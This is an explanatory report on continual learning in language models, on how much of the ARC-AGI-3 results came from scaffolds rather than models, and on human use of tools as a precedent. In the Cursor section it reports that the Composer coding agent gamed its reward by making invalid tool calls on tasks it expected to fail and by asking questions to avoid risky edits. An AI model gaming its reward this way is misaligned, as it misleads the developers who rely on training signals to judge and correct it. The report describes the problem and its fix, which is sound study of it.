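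Aschenbrenner had noted that models had no way to turn what they learn in context into lasting skill, and this method tries directly to give them one. It should also cause less forgetting than imitating the expert word for word, because the teacher is the same model and still writes much as it did before. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model trained to imitate the experts was.

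Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It learned to answer chemistry questions, call tools and handle medical cases, and largely kept each skill while learning the next. When it was trained by ordinary imitation instead, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89 percent of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary imitation and 91 percent for a model given the right article in its context window. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80 percent after ordinary imitation.

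The gains on new skills persisted when the model had up to 128 tries per question, so the training did more than make its occasional successes reliable. But the method depends on how well a model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary imitation for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary imitation and still causes some forgetting. It also needs expert answers, whereas offices mostly produce complaints, half-finished drafts and conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from such material to future work.

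### Training on the text being read

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on the text it is reading. The model can look back at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it compares its predictions with the actual text and adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Those adjustments preserve information from earlier text. Each of these layers also has a second set of weights that stays fixed during reading, to protect what the model learned in its initial training.

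Updating an ordinary model's weights as it reads helps only slightly, because its original training prepared it to predict well with fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore include these updates in training. They let the model update itself as it reads a text, measure how well it predicts along the way, and adjust its starting weights so that it predicts better when it learns this way.

The researchers tested models with up to 3 billion weights. At that size, their method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer that could look back at the whole text, and it kept this advantage up to 128,000 tokens, where it was also 2.7 times faster at reading the text. But it was very poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard model found it 99 percent of the time and theirs found it 6 percent of the time.

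This result fits the division of labour that Patel's editors illustrate. A sense of what an audience enjoys might survive this kind of compression, but a customer's order number needs to be stored in a file. However, the method restarts from the same weights for each new text, so it extends memory within a session but does not yet produce lasting improvement.

### Sutton and Javed's case for never stopping

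Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital, and he finds it odd that the field needs a special name for it. He and Javed argue from their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. This is a good argument against an agent that never changes, but it doesn't show that the agent must change its weights, since it can also update a file.

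According to the podcast's summary, Sutton bases his claim that forgetting is curable on the ideas behind *continual backpropagation*, an algorithm developed by Dohare, Sutton and other colleagues. Their experiments concern a different problem from forgetting, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new.

Researchers trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in turn, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, although the tasks were no harder. A simulated ant learning to walk also got worse each time the researchers changed the friction of the floor. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. This collapse weakens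 the suggestion, reported by Infinite Faculty, that loss of plasticity comes from artificially abrupt changes between tasks.

Many units in the failing networks had become inactive. Continual backpropagation is ordinary training that also resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. This kept the image networks learning for as long as the experiments ran. A penalty on large weights, which many developers already use, also worked well on the image tasks.

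These experiments strongly support the claim that standard training can make a network less able to learn, and that the remedy can be simple, but they only weakly support the claim that forgetting is curable. In the shoe example, resetting unused units would not stop training from lowering *b*. One image experiment kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result. None of the experiments used a language model.

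*The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) describes Sutton's newer design, in which the system learns a separate step size for each weight. This bears more directly on forgetting, because a small step for *b* and a large one for *c* would protect the answer about coats. It is an open question whether a system can learn good step sizes for billions of weights.

### Notes first, weights later

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that constantly changing the weights is a mistake. They propose a system with a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory outside the core. New experience goes into the long-term memory at once, and the agent can look it up later. The system waits until a good deal has accumulated before replaying it to train the core model, with the aim of improving general skills rather than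 memorizing each item. The plan resembles a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and the cortex learns from them slowly.

A note stored outside the weights is quick to add, easy to delete and doesn't disturb other notes, but it rarely helps with a new kind of problem. Knowledge stored in the weights generalizes better, but it is all mixed together. Dorovatas and colleagues add that frequent weight updates take a lot of compute and need careful tuning each time, and that test-time training and sparse updates are still prone to forgetting.

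This plan is sensible, but it comes without experiments and leaves open the hardest decision, which is what notes to put in the weights. Infinite Faculty says a similar combination may be enough, but also suggests that a sharp boundary between fast and slow learning may itself be the problem, because brains learn at every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

### Models that already learn from their users

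Greenblatt had seen no ordinary product that trained a model on feedback from its own work. The code editor Cursor now does this. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

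0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by speaking up only when *p* is above 25 percent. Each round of release and data collection takes up to two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The gains are modest, but they come from learning from the consequences of the model's own actions in normal use, which Sutton had said language models don't do.

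Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. The training system at first discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking the user questions instead of making risky edits. The team fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

All Cursor users share the same weights. The model can learn what programmers in general accept, but it will not learn the online shop's tax rules this way.

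### Separate weights for each user

The most obvious obstacle to giving every customer their own model is cost. One copy of a model can serve many people at once. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* estimates that a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 100 gigabytes, so a million separate copies would need 100 million gigabytes. An *adapter*, a small set of added weights like those in LoRA, makes this more practical. If each adapter were a thousandth of the model's size, a million of them would need 100,000 gigabytes. Adapters also leave the original weights intact, so removing a bad adapter restores whatever the model seemed to have forgotten.

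Jessy Lin, the lead author of the sparse-memory paper, co-founded Engram, a company that trains adapters for individual teams and names Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. Lin argues that retrieval finds only what someone thinks to look for, while a model with a team's work in its weights might notice an unexpected connection. Her co-founder Dan Biderman says such a model can sometimes answer with at most a hundredth of the usual number of tokens. They gave no figures on how widely customers use the adapters, and Lin said everyone was still waiting for an AI intern that gets better as people teach it. Engram also needs access to a model's weights, so it can't train adapters for the leading closed models unless their makers grant that access.

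Privacy is easier to protect with separate adapters than with one shared model, but it is still difficult. If a client asks a company to erase a contract, the company can delete the file, but nobody can reliably find everything that training on it changed in an adapter. The company may have to retrain the adapter without the contract. A team's adapter could also reveal one member's confidential files to another, whereas a retrieval system can check permissions before it opens a file.

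Updating a model's weights while it is in use also makes it harder to test. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Cursor can run its tests before each release because it has only one Composer to test. A company that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 teams every night would produce 365,000 versions a year, any of which might have learned a trick like Composer's broken tool calls.

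### Post-training or a concession?

Self-distillation and Cursor's updates are ordinary post-training, except that Cursor never stops training. Memory layers and test-time training do more than add to an existing model, because they also change the network's design or its original training. But all these methods are deep learning, and so is continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues present as evidence that loss of plasticity is not inherent in neural networks.

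Anyone who adopts these methods concedes to the skeptics that a model with frozen weights and good notes is not enough for some kinds of learning. Sutton's position, as Patel summarizes it, is stronger. It holds that learning on the job needs a new architecture, which will then make a separate training phase unnecessary. Cursor's models are evidence against the first part, at least for learning from a large group of users, because they learn on the job without a new architecture. They don't test the second part, because they had extensive training before anyone used them.

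## How much of the ARC-AGI-3 result came from the model and how much from the scaffold?

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test how well a system explores, plans and learns. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. These models can keep what they learn about a game only in the context window or in notes, and the scaffold controls both. Models and scaffolds both improved over those eight months, and the most widely repeated comparison of scores is between systems that differ in both.

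### How the scoring works

Each game has several levels. Each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click a cell of the coloured grid. The first level is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

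If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 percent, and ARC Prize stops an agent that takes five times as many. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think or run code for any length of time between moves without losing points.

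Because the scoring squares efficiency and gives unfinished levels zero, two agents with the same score may have played very differently. An agent that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 percent. So would an agent that matched the baseline on levels worth 63 percent of the points and then got stuck.

### One model in three scaffolds

At launch, ARC Prize ran every model in the same plain scaffold, with a prompt of a few sentences and no tools. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored less. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score at the end of June was still only 1.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores from July, 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.

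Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to ARC Prize's scaffold, which deleted the model's private chain of thought after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

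OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games.

This finding casts doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis in May, which attributed the low scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to the models themselves. ARC Prize said they often noticed what an action did but missed the general rule, or beat a level without learning why. But GPT-5.5 also kept returning to old theories, which is roughly what one would expect from a player that can't see why it dropped them. The loss of earlier reasoning explains Opus 4.7's confident mistakes less well. It also can't have been Sol's only problem, since Sol still did worse than the average tester when its reasoning was kept.

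In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored far higher with the same model. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against every move so far, and plan by running it.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official scaffold | 13.3% |
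| OpenAI's settings (reasoning kept, old context compacted) | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99.0 percent. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, either with Sol at a higher reasoning setting or with Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8, and kept the better result. This somewhat inflates the scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 38 to 95 percent.

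Comparisons between game sets are much less reliable than those in this table. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO scaffold raised Opus 5's score from 30 percent to 100 percent. The baseline matches ARC Prize's semi-private score, but NVIDIA presumably got its 100 percent on the public games, since ARC Prize doesn't release the semi-private ones. It's also unclear which set is harder, because the benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

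### Keeping a model's reasoning or supplying a method

OpenAI's settings add no knowledge of the games, and any OpenAI customer can use them. Schema gives the model a procedure that Schema's designers worked out for games like these, and it also lets the model run code, which ARC Prize's official runs don't. The 57-point gap between the two scaffolds came from the model's reasoning, the code and the designers' procedure working together, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

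Some help is specific to individual games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the public games. An agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4 percent after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The second score is strong evidence that the manuals were useful, but it gives little evidence of how Gemini would handle a game that nobody had explained to it.

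ARC Prize had tested whether purpose-built scaffolds work on new games. Before launch, it hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, then ran these on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, lets the model search its own history with Python code. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 percent with or without the scaffold.

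*ARC-AGI-3* seems to go too far in taking this as clear evidence that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked from, so the 97.1 percent score is itself a successful transfer, and two games can't show how common either outcome is. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and operate the controls, so an inability to do either can't excuse the models' low scores.

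Other developers found that adding more of their own method didn't help. Tufa Labs won the competition's first milestone prize in June with an open model of 27 billion weights that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that hand-crafted tools made this model play worse, and that Tufa Labs credited its gains to image input and better base models. The third-place team's scaffold could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but the team's best run had all the extra features switched off. So Schema's result may come more from the code than from the designers' instructions, though Tufa Labs used a much smaller model and ARC Prize scored it on hidden games.

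### GPT-6 Astra with and without its own reasoning

In his reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that companies' different settings could make comparisons less equal. The Decoder adds that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July also came from the scaffold.

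When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $1,000) for the semi-private games:

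| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

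ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the Provider Adapter added more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, even though there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of that gain presumably came from a better record of the game itself.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Even so, the 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

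The scores that spread after the launch were 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. The technology news site TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but its later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, 55 points more than Sol. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37 points.

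The split would be different if the scaffold had changed first. Sol has no matching score in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. If it gained the same 25 points there as on the public games with OpenAI's settings, it would reach about 33 percent, leaving 67 points for the new model. On these rough figures, the model accounts for between 55 and 67 of the 92 points. The two estimates differ because the gain from each change depends on the other. A good record seems to help Astra more than Sol, and no score can exceed 100 percent.

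This assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. In July, OpenAI described a scaffold that kept short visible notes and deleted the oldest messages. In September, ARC Prize described one in which a model keeps chosen notes "throughout the environment", which may be the same arrangement. Neither ARC Prize's testing policy nor its documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, mentions a change, but the documentation calls the software a beta version. If notes had become easier to keep, some of the 55 points would be due to the scaffold. Running Sol again in the September version would show whether they were.

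Practice on similar games could also account for part of the model's gain. ARC Prize suspects in its benchmark paper that this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour, although the prompt hadn't given the numbers or named the test. The public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for five months when Astra came out. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorizing them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize reports no sign of such training in Astra.

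### The tools Astra built

Astra invented a shorthand for the games in the notes it carried forward. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed, in order, changes to two mechanisms that Astra identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and the turn number. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

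ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research scaffold with a protected space for running code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for plans. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for guards that move, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. Another group, Strands Agents, used PRO-LONG's approach in its own software, and its agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. Strands Agents also cites the PRO-LONG research as finding that the approach scored about as well as Schema and another specialized scaffold while using between a sixth and a quarter as many billed tokens.

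Schema's designers told their models to write a program for each game, test it and plan with it. Two months later, Astra did much the same with tools it had made itself. In April, ARC Prize had predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would become part of the models themselves, as chain-of-thought prompting had with o1. Still, ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

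### Results in November and December

By November, several models were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's list of results gives 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the scaffold, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives some scores for each one:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (scaffold not named, but presumably this one) |
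| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking of the three models depends on the scaffold. Their scores are within 3 points of each other in the Provider Adapter but span 31 points in the Standard harness, where Fable overtakes Astra. The Standard harness distinguishes the models better, but some of the gap probably comes from how well each model decides what to write down.

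Entries in ARC Prize's competition have to run offline, so they can't call commercial models, and they play the fully private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.6 percent. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100 percent.

This is better evidence of transfer than the Duke experiment, since developers had never seen any of the games that decided the result. But they knew the format and could train a model and build a scaffold for it, so the score doesn't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke scaffold, shared the competition's best-paper prize with colleagues. Their method gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did, which it can search with code.

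### What counts as a fair test

In April, ARC Prize planned to keep scaffolds off its official leaderboard. It now reports both conditions but still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models, because every model gets the same interface and has to select what to keep without help. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness. OpenAI objects that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them this way in ChatGPT and Codex.

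OpenAI has the better argument about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier and would have played badly otherwise. But the Standard harness tests whether a model can pick out what a later step will need, a skill that matters for any job too long for the context window. Astra's 62.7 percent suggests that it was much worse at this than at playing the games. ARC Prize also can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps, so outsiders can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

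In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. According to TNW, OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived, based on the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and had said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove it. Unlike most real situations, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

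## Do writing and tools in human thought set a precedent?

ARC Prize's human testers played without even a scratch pad, but people seldom work that way. Accountants use spreadsheets, and almost anyone who has to multiply large numbers uses a pen or a phone. Unaided human memory and reasoning are limited, and people rely on writing, notation and instruments for much of what they can do. Nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence, so, the argument goes, a language model's need for notes and tools shouldn't count against it either.

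Zhou and colleagues build their survey of agents on this comparison. They describe speech, writing, printing and computers as steps by which people moved mental work out of their heads, and they see scaffolds as the same process in machines. They also borrow the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that an aid often changes the task without changing the ability. A shopping list, for example, lets shoppers recognize items instead of recalling them, but it doesn't improve their memory.

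The human use of writing and other tools can support the modest claim that needing tools isn't in itself a sign of missing intelligence. It isn't enough alone to support the more ambitious claim that scaffolds will make up for what models lack, as writing made up for the limits of human memory, because a tool only helps a mind that can use it. Even the modest claim has exceptions. Schools ban calculators from some examinations because they want to know what pupils can do alone.

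### Four chunks and a sheet of paper

People can keep very little in mind at once. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated the limit at roughly seven items. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later experiments and argued that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. For example, the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 can be remembered as four chunks. The limit also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites an experiment in which people recalled around eight digits but only about six words. When experimenters stopped people from silently repeating the items, recall fell to about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

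The usual way to multiply 343 by 822 is to multiply 343 by each digit of 822 in turn, which gives 686, 6,860 and 274,400, and then add the three rows to get 281,946. Suppose someone doing this in their head has added the first two rows and is nearly through the third. The last step of that row is 3 × 8, plus a 3 carried from the step before.

| What the person has to keep track of | In the head | On paper |
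|---|---|---|
| 343 and its current multiplier, 8 | 4 digits | in view |
| The first two rows | 4 digits (their sum, 7,546) | in view |
| The digits of the third row so far, 44 | 2 digits | in view |
| The carried 3 | 1 digit | 1 digit, or in view if written down |
| The fact that this row counts hundreds | 1 fact | clear from where the digits stand |

That makes eleven digits to hold in memory while doing another sum. Even if each number counts as one chunk, that is five chunks, one more than Cowan's average. On paper, the person needs to remember at most the carried 3. Paper stores the numbers, but the person still has to recall that 3 × 8 is 24 and apply the rule for what to do next.

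The example comes from *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 chapter in which David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton defended neural networks against an early version of the skeptics' complaint. If the brain is a network that settles on patterns and doesn't apply logical rules, how can people do logic or mathematics? They answered that people arrange symbols on paper so that the next step is easy to see, write that step down, and look again. They called these ideas highly speculative, but the cycle they described is much like a model writing a chain of thought.

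A context window of a million tokens holds far more than the four chunks that fit in human working memory. People need paper because their working memory is so small, whereas a model needs files because its window is emptied after each session, which doesn't happen to human long-term memory.

### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, not even "one", as Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found in *Number as a cognitive technology*. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used the word *hói* for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six.

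Fourteen adults then had to match a number of spools with the same number of balloons. When the spools stayed visible in a row, they could put one balloon beside each, and they got 54 of 56 trials right. When the experimenter hid the row before they answered, they got 24 of 56 right. In the hardest task, the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup, and nine of the adults got 12 of 36 right. Their errors grew with the number of spools, as errors do when people estimate. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand exact equality but lack a tool for keeping track of an exact number across time or space.

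An earlier study by Peter Gordon found errors even in the simplest task, and he inferred that the Pirahã had no concept of exact quantity. Frank's team suspects that Gordon's test objects, batteries on an uneven surface, rolled about. The matter isn't settled, and Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* notes that two leading researchers on number, Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke, doubted the newer result. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* also describes language as basic to recognizing quantities above three. The disagreement resembles the one about post-training. On Frank's reading, number words let people use an understanding they already have, while on Gordon's they create it.

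Clearer evidence comes from people who know number words but are kept from using them. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, gave the same tasks to 35 English speakers while they repeated a radio news broadcast aloud as they heard it, which kept them from counting in words. In the cup task they estimated, as the Pirahã had. In a similar experiment described by De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, American students answered only 47 percent of such trials correctly. We wouldn't conclude that these people had lost their grasp of number, so failure without a tool can be poor evidence about understanding. But the English speakers did much better than the Pirahã when the row was hidden, because they improvised ways of keeping track that didn't need words.

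### How a cockpit remembers

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a case in which the tools do nearly all of the remembering. An airliner has to slow down before landing, and its wings can't hold it up at low speed unless the crew extends panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes how the crew of an MD-80 handles this:

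1. One pilot reads the weight from a display, say 122,000 pounds, and opens a booklet at the card for that weight.
2. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials to speeds on the card, here 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.
3. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting.

With the bugs, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a marker, instead of remembering the numbers, reading the dial and comparing the two. Hutchins insists that the bugs don't improve anyone's memory. He calls them "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

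His account is based on observing over 100 flights rather than on an experiment, but it shows how a system can remember reliably even though its members need to remember very little. Skeptics can also use it to argue that if the pilots' own memory is no better than before, a directory of notes doesn't improve a model's memory either. Whether the ability belongs to the whole system is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the extended mind.

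Hutchins also saw pilots use the instruments in ways their makers hadn't planned. Another marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. Pilots have to call out any error of more than five knots, so they check whether the needle points at the marker's body. The engineers chose the width only to make the marker easy to find without hiding too much of the scale.

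### Donald's third kind of memory

The psychologist Merlin Donald gives external memory a much larger place in human thought. In *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, he argues that over the past two million years people gained three ways of representing the world that their closest primate relatives lack. The first is mimetic skill, or acting things out with the body, and the second is language. Both are stored in the brain. The third is external symbols such as writing, which depend on technology. Donald thinks these symbols altered the structure of human memory, so that people now use their biological memory differently.

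If Donald is right, it's somewhat odd to compare a bare language model with a literate adult, even one with no pen in hand, because years of reading and writing have shaped how that adult thinks. This is the best support for the argument from human tools. But Donald also says that each of the three systems rests on a capacity to invent, and that people keep inventing new symbols and testing them on one another. Skeptics can fairly ask whether models have that capacity.

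### Who invents the tools?

People made their own tools, while programmers made most of the tools that models use, but each individual also inherits nearly all of theirs. Pupils are taught long multiplication, for example, and don't have to invent it. The 1986 chapter suggests that inventing a new notation might be the highest human intellectual ability, and that people usually receive notations from their culture, which builds them slowly out of older ones. If intelligence required inventing such things, most people would not count as intelligent.

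This reply works for large inventions but not for small ones, which are common. In *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026), 137 students planned the shortest route through eight places on a map that also showed ten others as distractions. They had to follow two rules about the order. Some could use a pen while planning, but nobody told them how. They marked the places to visit, noted the ordering rules on the map and drew their progress, which let them solve much of the problem by eye. Students who got the pen only after practising without it used two or three such methods almost at once and finished each map about 30 seconds sooner.

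Models can do some of this now. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used its own shorthand and programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Models also pick up new tools quickly when a written description is enough. But the skill a model gains by training in one scaffold may carry over only partly to others, whereas a person who has learned one spreadsheet program can usually use another well.

### Taking tools inward

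People can also learn to do without a tool by imagining it. Trained abacus users can calculate quickly on an imagined abacus. Rumelhart and his colleagues thought that mental arithmetic in general works this way, since people first learn to multiply on paper and then picture the paper. On their view, a person who solves a problem without any aid may have gained the ability by using one earlier.

A model with frozen weights can't make this change by itself, however often it uses a tool. Its developers have to train it further. In experiments by Gai, Block and Risteski, such training fully replaced the scaffold only in larger models.

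People don't reliably internalize what their tools do for them either. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes reminders and calendars as highly effective, but according to *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025), people who save information externally tend to memorize it less well. In the route-planning experiment, students who had practised with the pen also did worse when they lost it. They took about 70 seconds longer per map, more than twice the time that others saved by gaining it. Without the pen they averaged about 234 seconds a map, while other students, planning without a pen for the first time, averaged about 218. These averages come from different groups, so the gap between them means little, but practice with the pen doesn't seem to have helped students plan without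 it. Students with strong spatial memory coped better with losing the pen.

### A day without notes

The most serious difference between a person with notes and a language model with files is in learning. A new employee who forgets her notebook will still know on Tuesday that a client lost his temper on Monday, who calmed him down and roughly how, even though she never decided to record any of it. An ordinary language model retains none of this unless its scaffold saved it. The model's files therefore have to replace the kind of memory that a person's notes only supplement.

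The closest human comparison to a language model that relies on notes is probably a person with severe amnesia who keeps a careful diary. Such a person may be highly intelligent despite needing the diary, but the diary doesn't fully replace the ability to learn from experience. Human use of writing and tools is a strong precedent for calculation and for keeping track of a long task, but a weak one for learning from experience, since no human society has had to rely on notes alone.

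Supporters can reply that a model starts with far more knowledge than a new employee and may need to learn less, which would make the difference smaller in practice. They can also point to methods that update weights during use, but in doing so they accept that notes aren't enough.

### Testing the differences

Researchers could check most of these differences in machines. To test invention, they could give a model an empty file and a command line, with no advice on how to use them, and compare its results with those from a scaffold that people designed for the task. To test how fast it learns tools, they could build a new one after the model's training ended and count how many attempts the model and a group of people each need to use it well.

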